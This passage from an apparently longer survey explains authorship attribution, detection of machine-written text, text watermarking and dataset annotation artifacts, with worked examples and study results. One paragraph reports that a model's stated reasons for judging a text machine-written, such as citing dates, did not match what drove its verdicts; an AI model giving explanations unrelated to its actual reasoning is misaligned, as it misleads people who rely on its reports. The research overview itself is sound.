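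Asking several times helps if the mistakes are independent. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, averaging four of them raises the recovered variance from 36% to 69% for a balanced feature. QA-Emb's averaging brought only a small gain, perhaps because its models share many mistakes. In Uzan and Pinter's tests, different models made mostly different errors when counting a letter, so averaging could work well there. When they looked for a letter's last position, most of the models made mistakes on many of the same words.

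Wrong answers also harm brain prediction less than this calculation suggests. In the faster version of QA-Emb, a small model imitates the answers of a larger one. It matched only 88.5% of them on new passages, yet it predicted brain activity almost as well as the larger model. Each prediction combines hundreds of questions over several overlapping passages, so many errors cancel out. Consistent errors don't. If Qwen counts 12 words in an 11-word sentence, it will probably make the same mistake on the next passage and the next prompt.

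## Why is a writer's style easier to recognise than to describe?

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays, now called the Federalist Papers, under the pseudonym Publius. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written twelve of them. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed all twelve to Madison, mainly by comparing how often each man used function words, which have a grammatical role and carry little of the subject matter. For example, Hamilton used "upon" regularly, and Madison hardly ever did.

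Anyone can check this difference once they know about it, but few readers would notice it unprompted.

### Counting common words

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed a more general method, called Delta, in 2002. It starts from the most frequent words in a collection of texts. Burrows used 150, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), and later users have usually chosen between 50 and 500. For each word i, we convert its rate f in a text D into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the rate differs from the collection's average:

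zᵢ(D) = (fᵢ(D) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of a candidate author A over all n words:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. This invented example uses two authors and three words, with rates given per 1,000 words.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Author A | Author B | Disputed text | z-score difference from A | z-score difference from B |
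|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 64 | 8 | 68 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| and | 30 | 4 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Delta is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 for author A and (0 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.0 for author B, so the method picks A. If we had added up the raw differences in rates, we would have picked B (4.5, against 10 for A), because "the" is so common that it would have outweighed "upon".

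We can also see why the method picked A, since "upon" supplies 2.5 of the 3.0 points that separate the text from B. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) provides a similar word-by-word breakdown for newer versions of Delta. With 150 words, however, the explanation may be 150 small contributions.

Each of these rates could go on a question list. "Does the text use 'upon' more than twice per 1,000 words?" is a clear question, and a program can answer it perfectly. It is harder to know which words to ask about. There are 551,300 ways to choose three words from 150, and the best three for separating Hamilton from Madison will probably be useless for another pair of writers. The writers can't help much, because they use these words unconsciously, as *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) points out. Delta avoids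 the problem by including every frequent word, but even specialists struggle to say what it picks up. The conference paper *Outliers or Key Profiles?* remarked that there was still no good explanation of why such a simple method works so well.

Short texts make the guessing harder. In a 100-word comment, author A would use "upon" 0.3 times on average and author B 0.05 times. If the uses are scattered at random, 74% of A's comments and 95% of B's won't contain the word. A reader who compares a few comments is very unlikely to spot the habit.

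### Learning style from who wrote what

According to Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, style has proved "too unwieldy" for people to annotate in detail. Researchers therefore train neural networks on texts labelled with their writers' usernames, so no expert has to describe how each text is written.

The best-known result is LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained on comments by a million Reddit users. It turns up to 16 comments by one person into a single vector of 512 numbers. In training, each batch contains 256 collections of comments, two from each of 128 users. For a given collection, the network tries to minimise

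−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the other collection by the same user, the sum covers all the other collections in the batch, and τ is 0.01. Because τ is so small, slight differences matter. If the matching collection has a similarity of 0.75 and a single rival has 0.70, the fraction in brackets is already 0.993.

The loss depends only on who wrote what, so the network can reduce it by using anything that distinguishes users, including their favourite topics. If one user always writes about chess and another about gardening, the network can tell them apart without learning anything about their style.

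Rivera Soto and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the same design on other kinds of writing. They measured how often the right author's other work appeared among the eight closest matches. A network trained on Amazon reviews succeeded for 83% of Amazon reviewers but only 24% of Reddit users. The network trained on Reddit transferred much better, succeeding for 66% of Reddit users and 69% of Amazon reviewers. The researchers attribute this partly to the amount of Reddit data and partly to its variety. They suggest that topic is a less reliable clue on Reddit because users there seem to write about a wider range of topics.

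Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for topic more directly. Each training example has a Reddit comment, another by the same person and one by someone else. They chose the third comment in one of three ways: at random, from the same subreddit (a forum devoted to one subject), or from the same conversation. When two people are answering the same post about open relationships, the topic is little help in telling who wrote which comment.

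The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Other person's comment in training | Tested on people in the same conversation | Tested on random people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The model trained on random comments scores highest when topic provides a clue, but does little better than guessing when that clue is removed. The model trained on conversations scores about the same on both tests, so it probably relies much less on topic.

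Even that model is influenced by content. In a harder test, Wegmann and colleagues gave the models a sentence and two options, one in the same style on a different topic and one with the same meaning in a different style. RoBERTa, the language model they started from, chose the option in the same style only 5% of the time. Training with random comments raised this to 24%, and training with conversations raised it to 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

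Wang and colleagues tested LUAR's design by hiding content words during training. In the most severe version, they masked every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, nearly half of the words. The resulting networks were generally only slightly worse at finding an author's other writing, and in some cases masking helped. So most of the information these networks need to recognise an author seems to remain without the subject matter, although the researchers doubt that anyone can remove content completely and leave style intact.

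These networks, like Delta, do better with longer samples. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR had an AUC of 0.76 on single blog posts and 0.96 on sets of five. A comparison of word use that gives rare words extra weight scored only 0.54. LUAR also remains competitive with later models. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), a version of it was the best of six style embeddings at separating same-author from different-author pairs.

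We can put some of what these embeddings capture into words. Wegmann and colleagues sorted 14,756 comments into seven clusters by their style vectors and read a few hundred from each. In one cluster, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation, compared with 37% elsewhere. Another contained most of the comments with "i" for "I" or "didnt" for "didn't". In a third, 90% had a different apostrophe character from the one in nearly all other comments, which may reflect the writer's phone or keyboard more than any choice. All of these features are easy to ask about, but few people would think to ask which apostrophe a writer uses. The researchers suspect they mostly found habits like these because they are the easiest to spot by eye.

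### Putting style into words

Language models can describe a text's style on request, so they could replace the expert annotators. Patel, Rao and colleagues used GPT-3 this way in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs* (2023) to build an embedding called LISA. They gave the model 93 prompts for each of 10,000 Reddit posts, some open-ended and some about a particular feature such as swearing or repeated words. They then had it rewrite its descriptions as short sentences beginning "The author". This produced about 1.3 million distinct sentences, of which they kept 768.

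LISA uses a smaller model, trained on GPT-3's descriptions, to score how likely each descriptive sentence is to be true of a text. For example, "The author is using a lighthearted tone" might score 0.95. LISA is therefore a question-defined representation with graded answers.

The researchers evaluated LISA on a test of matching sentences by style. The test covers four features: formality, complexity, digits used in place of letters (as in "numb3r") and contractions. Guessing would score 0.50.

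| Representation | Formality | Complexity | Digits | Contractions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| LISA | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LISA, reweighted | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Word-category counts | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The reweighted version multiplies each of the 768 scores by a weight learned from LUAR's training data, and beats both opaque embeddings. But all four features already have names, so the test favours a list of named features. It doesn't measure how well LISA recognises authors, and it can't show whether LISA misses habits that nobody has named. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that 768 fixed descriptions can't properly represent the word counts that forensic linguists use, because there are too many possible counts to list.

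Some of the answers are also wrong. When the researchers checked 2,000 of LISA's highest-scoring descriptions, they found basic errors in 10% and misleading associations in another 6%. For example, LISA gave "The author uses two exclamation marks" a score of 1.00 for "13 POT MORDE BABY WOOOOOOOOOOOO", which contains none. The model seems to have learned to associate that description with excited writing, so the score carries information about excitement that isn't in its label.

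Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, started from LUAR's opaque embedding and tried to describe it. They averaged the vectors for each of 4,142 forum users and clustered similar users. Language models then described the style of the users' posts, and the researchers condensed these descriptions into 1,470 features, such as "passive voice" and "rhetorical questions". They labelled each cluster with the features that are unusually common in it. To explain a new text, the system finds the nearest clusters and reports their features.

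Replacing a text's LUAR vector with its similarities to the cluster centres reduced accuracy somewhat. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent) rose from 0.06 to about 0.09 for LUAR, and from 0.02 to about 0.06 for a version trained further on these forums. The new similarity scores correlated at 0.79 with the original ones in both cases.

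However, these figures don't show how much accuracy the descriptions keep, because the system doesn't use them to make predictions. It compares texts by their distances from the cluster centres, so it would score the same if every description were a random string.

Two small studies with people tested the descriptions. In the first, three annotators rated how well features applied to 40 new texts, on a scale from 1 (nowhere) to 3 (often). Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41, compared with 2.10 for those from the least similar cluster, and had the higher average for 72% of the texts. So the descriptions contain some information, but many are general enough to fit almost any text.

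In the second study, four people tried to pick which of three texts had the same author as a given text. On the cases the model got right, they averaged 57% without explanations and 77% with them. The explanations may not have helped them see the style, though, because texts near the same clusters get similar descriptions, and a person could find the model's answer just by matching those. When the model was wrong, they failed with or without explanations.

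A more recent experiment worked in the opposite direction, from descriptions to text. *PersonalBench* (2026) had a language model, Qwen 3 32B, imitate 50 bloggers using four methods. In one test, as *Theory-Grounded Evaluation* describes it, another language model writes five yes/no questions about each author's style traits and counts how many the imitation satisfies. One method, which extracts a profile of the author, raised the share of matching traits from 38% to 54%.

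All four methods failed by LUAR's measure. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against their target, so they resembled the target less than a random other blogger did. They did move slightly towards the right person, scoring 0.497 against their target and 0.459 against the wrong blogger. A text can therefore satisfy more of the questions about an author's style and still be far from that author in the embedding, partly because the language model has a recognisable style of its own. However, there were only five questions, and a longer list might have exposed more of the difference.

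### Must a style feature be traceable to marks in the text?

Patel et al. and Alshomary et al. treat a feature as interpretable if a person can understand its description, such as "The author is using formal and professional language". Zeng, Alipoormolabashi et al. (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, think this standard is too weak for evidence in a criminal investigation or a court. They require a feature to be traceable, meaning that its value rests on evidence in the text that anyone can reproduce. They reject "formality" because reasonable people can disagree about how formal a text is. They also reject LISA's features because a language model generated them, and its output doesn't show how it arrived at them.

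The other studies' results partly support this objection. Alshomary and colleagues' annotators agreed only modestly about which features applied, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patel and colleagues compared their model's scores for "The author uses informal language" with human judgments of formality, and found a correlation of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.20 on another. Patel and colleagues can show a reader which sentences in a passage raised a score, but the reader still can't recalculate it.

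Zeng and colleagues use Gram2vec, a program that computes the rates of more than 600 features, such as function words, punctuation marks and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. In one piece of fan fiction, it found far more adjectives directly before proper nouns than usual. A reader can confirm this by underlining "vengeful Sith", "fallen Master", "former Senator" and "wounded Padawan", but few people would have thought to ask about that pattern.

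The same example shows that people can trace a feature to the text and still disagree about whether it is part of the author's style. The passage is a *Star Wars* story, and most of these nouns are titles from that world, so the pattern may come from the subject as much as from the writer. "Formal tone" is less precise than a list of rates, but it gives a reader some idea of what the writing is like.

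Traceable features also seem to cost a lot of accuracy. The table gives the AUC for deciding whether two texts have the same author.

| Representation | Reddit | Amazon | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2vec | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gram2vec and a second feature program | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LUAR | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The second program adds features such as readability, vocabulary richness and emotion, but closes very little of the gap. Zeng and colleagues recover most of the accuracy by adding a neural correction to Gram2vec's score, but this makes part of each decision opaque again.

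The gap of about 0.2 probably overstates the disadvantage of traceable features, because the researchers trained LUAR further on about 50,000 labelled pairs from each dataset but compared the Gram2vec vectors by plain cosine similarity. That measure gives no extra weight to the features that best distinguish writers. Learning a weight for each feature from the same pairs might recover some of the difference while keeping every feature traceable.

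## How can machine-written text be detected when readers cannot say what gives it away?

Language models have writing habits too, so detecting machine-written text is a kind of authorship attribution. It has one advantage over comparing Hamilton with Madison, because a program can compute the probability that a language model assigns to each word of a disputed text, and models tend to write words to which they assign high probability.

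### Measuring how predictable a text is

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) colours each word by its rank among a model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red and the rest purple. This invented example scores the last three words of "The soup was too hot to eat" and "The soup was too brown to trust".

| Word | Probability | Rank | Surprisal |
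|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| to | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| eat | 1/4 | 1 | 2 bits |
| brown | 1/256 | 40 | 8 bits |
| to | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| trust | 1/512 | 150 | 9 bits |

The first ending is entirely green. The second has a yellow word and a red one, and averages 6 bits per word, compared with 1.3 for the first, so it looks more human. In a small test with 50 articles from each of six sources, a readout that used the share of words in each colour had an AUC of 0.87, while one that used word counts had an AUC of 0.63. Most of the machine-written articles came from GPT-2.

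Predictability also depends on the subject, so a human cliché can score lower than a machine's account of something obscure. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compare each text with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. A second model replaces a few short stretches of the text, and repeats this to make many rewrites.
2. The suspected author, a language model, scores the original and every rewrite.
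3. A program subtracts the original's total surprisal S(x) from the rewrites' average.

d(x) = average of S(rewrites) − S(x)

If the model wrote the text, the original tends to sit near a local peak of probability, and almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to a human text are more likely to be mixed, with some raising its probability and others lowering it. DetectGPT measures this difference with d, the mean surprisal of the rewrites minus the surprisal of the original. Suppose the "hot" ending has a surprisal of 4 bits and three rewrites of it have 6, 7 and 8 bits. Then d = 7 − 4 = 3. If the "brown" ending has 18 bits and its rewrites have 13, 17 and 21 bits, d = 17 − 18 = −1. DetectGPT also divides d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' surprisals, which gives 3 and −0.25.

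DetectGPT's average AUC on news articles by five models was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method. But it has to score up to 100 rewrites of each text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this by using the model's probabilities for each token separately.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) presents another way to allow for the subject. Its score is a ratio:

average surprisal of the text / average surprisal of a second model's predictions

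An "observer" model is used to calculate both averages. The numerator is how surprising the observer finds the text, and the denominator is how surprising it finds the words that a closely related model would choose at the same points. For example, a machine-written fable about tax law might average 3.6 bits per token, which is high enough to look human. If the second model's choices average 4.5 bits, the ratio is only 0.8, which suggests a machine. Another text with the same 3.6-bit average would look human if the second model's choices averaged 3 bits, because the ratio would be 1.2.

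Unlike these methods, trained classifiers need examples of machine-written text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the makers of Pangram, a commercial detector, train a neural network on human texts and closely matched machine-written texts. Like Wegmann and colleagues' use of comments from the same conversation, this matching keeps the network from relying on topic.

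### Accuracy against recent models

Methods that measure predictability have become less reliable. In *WaveDetect* (2026), Binoculars had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 on four model families from 2023 and 2024. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested both methods on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions, the newest from August 2026. When set to flag 1% of human abstracts, each method missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version.

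*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.1% on passages from mathematical papers. Five leading models had each regenerated missing passages using the rest of the paper. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that each method caught when working from the papers' source code.

| Method | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, punctuation, vocabulary richness and similar features | 1.4% | 0.0% |
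| Binoculars | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Pangram 4, with its own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Pangram 4, with an adjusted threshold | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Language model trained on such passages | 95.7% | 93.8% |

The features that are easiest to name detected almost no machine-written text, and word frequencies detected about a third as much as the trained model. A looser threshold would improve the simple methods' results, and the method in the last row had the advantage of training on the same kind of passage. Even so, the gap between features that people can read and ones that they can't is large.

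Predictability may now be a poor test for machine-written text because the scoring model differs so much from the model that wrote the text. DetectGPT was designed to score a text with the same model that might have written it, but companies often reveal only a few of their models' token probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) gives an example in which the three likeliest continuations of "President" have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, and the method has to estimate how the remaining 0.28 is divided among other tokens.

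Later training also changes how models write. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the most accurate detectors also show the clearest difference between a model's text before and after this training. They may be detecting habits that models acquire during the training, which a different model wouldn't necessarily predict.

Trained detectors can learn those habits, but the habits change between model versions. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of a version's rewrites when trained on that same version. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but just 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites.

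The failures largely track differences in word frequency. The more two versions' vocabularies differed, the worse detection transferred between them (a rank correlation of −0.85), and a detector that used only word frequencies failed in the same cases. So there is no single machine style that a question could target. In a sample of 40 abstracts, GPT-5 used more dashes than the original author in 13, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in none. Llama used "we" less often than the author in 28 abstracts, and GPT-5 did in only 7.

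Together, the 23 detectors caught nearly all the machine-written text but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. A single detector trained on all the versions falsely flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Commercial detectors also favour missing machine text over accusing people:

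- Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts, but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the version.
- Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).
- Pangram and its competitor GPTZero rarely labelled admissions essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). False alarms increased when the label "mixed" also counted.

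### Can readers say what gives a text away?

Untrained readers mostly can't detect machine-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 4,600 people judge whether job, dating and hospitality profiles were written by a person or by a language model of the time. In the three main experiments, people were right 50–52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

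Readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, and they shared some wrong ideas about the cues. For example, they were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to a machine if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also took long words as a sign of a machine, but long words were more common in human profiles. They took family topics as a sign of a person, although these didn't distinguish human profiles from machine-written ones.

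The researchers also had other people judge whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote it. A rule that labeled a profile machine-written if any rater said yes to either question was right 58.8% of the time. These two narrow questions worked better than asking directly whether a machine wrote the profile, probably because they kept readers from relying on misleading cues.

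Gehrmann and colleagues showed students the statistics in a coloured display. The 35 students identified 54.2% of texts correctly without the display and 72.3% with it. They always used the display second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But practice with feedback didn't help the readers in Jakesch and colleagues' study, so the display probably accounts for most of the improvement. It gave students information they could use but couldn't get by reading, such as that a word was a model's 150th choice.

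People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the nine seldom used language models or never used them for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human-written ones. The other five, who often wrote or edited with these models, flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 4% of the human-written ones. Across all 300 articles in the study, the majority vote of those five was wrong only once.

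These experts could give reasons for their judgments. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar, originality and quotations in about a quarter each. For example, they noticed sentences that always list three things, and invented experts who all talk alike. One noticed that the same names kept appearing, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles did include an Emily or a Sarah. All of these signs could be written as questions to ask about a text.

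But the experts' reasons were incomplete, and some were wrong for new models. One expert, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, which writes more informally. The experts' clues didn't reliably help language models either. Russell and colleagues compiled them into a guidebook and gave it to two models. On o1-pro's articles, it raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 57% to 80% but lowered o1's from 40% to 13%. There were only 30 such articles, so the exact figures are uncertain.

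### Words that are too common

Vocabulary is the clue experts use most, and it is easier to measure across many texts than in one. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) measures excess words the way pandemic studies measured excess deaths, by comparing the actual number with the number expected from earlier years. If a word is expected in 2% of abstracts but appears in 6%, and nothing else made it more popular, then language models put it into at least 4% of abstracts.

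The same word is weak evidence of whether any single abstract was machine-written. A third of the abstracts that contain it would have contained it anyway, and 94% of all abstracts don't contain it. Words can also become popular for reasons unrelated to machine writing. "Mitogenome" appeared more often than expected in 2016, mostly because of a single journal.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the figure for open-access papers at 89% by the end of 2025. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the second comes from a new method and from full papers, which are much longer than abstracts and so more likely to contain traces of a language model.

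### Which model wrote it?

Individual models have recognisable habits too. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained embedding models to tell the outputs of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart. The trained models were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers trace the signal to word frequencies, but it persisted when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. A summary keeps little of the original wording, so some of the signal must lie in the content of each model's outputs. Differences in content should be easier to ask about than a shift in word frequencies.

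Strong models can now recognise these differences without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models a single text and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. The three best named the right company for at least 97% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

They also described each company's style similarly: hedging and aphorisms for GPT, dry wit and quiet endings for Claude, and piled-up adjectives and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. But the best of the three named the exact model only 11% of the time. All three attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. This fits reports that some companies train on their competitors' outputs.

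The same approach also identifies some individual writers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,136 confidential conference reviews. Success seems to depend on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers it labeled as unfamiliar.

### Asking a model instead of using its probabilities

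While the probability methods declined, simply asking a model whether a text is machine-written began to work. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at this question rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and falsely flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

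Machine writing is harder to detect when a person has also worked on the text. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) tests detection on texts that change from human to machine writing in stages. At one intermediate stage, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 48–60%, depending on the kind of text. Fable 5.2 recognized machine prose only 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas.

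These results suggest that "Was this text machine-written?" could be added to a question list if the answerer is strong enough. But Desai and colleagues had the models list their observations, quote the text and weigh the evidence. Asking for reasons improved accuracy, and one model gained over 10 points at judging who had the ideas behind machine-written prose. An answerer that produces a single token, as in QA-Emb, would probably do worse.

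The reasons a model gives for judging a text human or machine-written may not be its real ones. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than language models. But when researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of Opus's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The dates apparently had little effect on its verdicts. When different models explained the same text, they mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less on which piece was decisive.

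### How good can any detector be?

Every detector depends on a difference between how people and machines write. The total variation distance, TV, measures the whole difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that human and machine writing give to any one set of texts. A detector that flags a share f of human texts can therefore flag at most f + TV of machine texts. If we plot this limit for every value of f and take the area under it, we get

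AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Mitchell and colleagues credit Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) with a bound on detector performance based on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, or catch more than 11% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones. If models wrote exactly as people do, TV would be zero and no detector could do better than chance.

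That would matter if better models always wrote more like people, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they do, because DetectGPT still worked on the largest public models of its day. The recent results support their doubt, since a detector trained on the right model version still catches nearly all of that version's rewrites. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text must therefore still be large for whole abstracts.

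TV also depends on the length of the text. When the two classes are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. In the earlier example of weak cues, accuracy rose from 52% with one cue to about 90% with 1,000 independent cues, so TV rises from 0.04 to about 0.8 and the upper limit on AUC rises from 0.54 to 0.98. Longer samples therefore help even when each sentence provides almost no evidence, though they help less if the cues are correlated.

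### Watermarks

A watermark increases the distance on purpose, but only for someone who has a secret key. Google DeepMind described one such system, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Google has deployed it in its Gemini chatbot. In simplified form, it chooses each token as follows:

1. A program uses the key and the last few tokens to assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. Without the key, these values look random.
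2. The model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities.
3. The program keeps the candidate with a 1. If the candidates have the same value, it picks one at random.

The full system starts with more candidates and runs a knockout tournament, using new values in each round. A random key favours either candidate equally often, so each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, stays the same as normal.

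To check a text, a program with the key counts the 1s. Ordinary text has about half. If c is the chance that both draws produce the same token, the expected share in watermarked text is

1/2 + (1 − c)/4

With c = 1/2, a 400-token text should have about 250 ones instead of 200. The count has a standard deviation of 10 by chance alone, so this excess of 50 is five standard deviations. If the wording is almost completely predictable, c is close to 1 and the watermark nearly disappears.

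"Does this text have more 1s than chance would produce?" is a clear question, and a program with the key can answer it almost instantly. A reader without the key can't, because the model might have chosen each word even without the watermark. Some other watermarks are provably undetectable without the key.

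## Can questions find the artifacts that classifiers pick up from a dataset?

Unlike watermarks, many statistical traces in a dataset are accidents of how people collected or labelled the examples. If such a trace predicts the label, it is a dataset artifact, and a classifier can score well by using it instead of learning the task.

### Telltale words

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides how the second (the hypothesis) relates to the first (the premise). The hypothesis is an entailment if the premise makes it definitely true, a contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction was "A woman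 is not taking money for any of her sticks".

The label depends on both sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal nothing about it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, it labeled 52–54% correctly, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

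To find the clues, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose the three labels are equally common, and "never" appears in 3% of contradictions but only 0.3% of the other hypotheses. It then appears in 1.2% of all hypotheses, and 1% of all hypotheses are contradictions that contain it. The fraction in brackets is 0.01 / (0.012 × 1/3) = 2.5, so the word and the label occur together 2.5 times as often as they would if they were unrelated.

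The highest-scoring words suggest how workers saved effort. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added adjectives or reasons. For contradictions, they used words like "nobody" or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Length also hinted at the label, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

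Each clue is easy to ask about once somebody has found it, as in "Does the sentence contain a negation?" But a short list of such questions wouldn't match the classifier's accuracy. In SNLI, each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction appears in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, so together they cover at most 6.2%, and the classifier must be using many more clues.

A recent experiment suggests that simple word features also capture much of what a neural model uses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a neural model that sees only hypotheses. A simple classifier used words and negation to predict whether that model would be more than 70% confident, and it was right over 78% of the time on new hypotheses. This accuracy doesn't measure how well the same features would predict the label.

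Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to their labels. Classifiers trained on these hypotheses did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI, so language models' writing may share patterns that the crowd workers' writing lacked.

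Naming an artifact also doesn't make it easy to remove. Gururangan and colleagues considered dropping every example that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. But if we delete all the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a clue that the label is entailment or neutral. They suggest balancing the clues across labels instead.

### Which collection did this picture come from?

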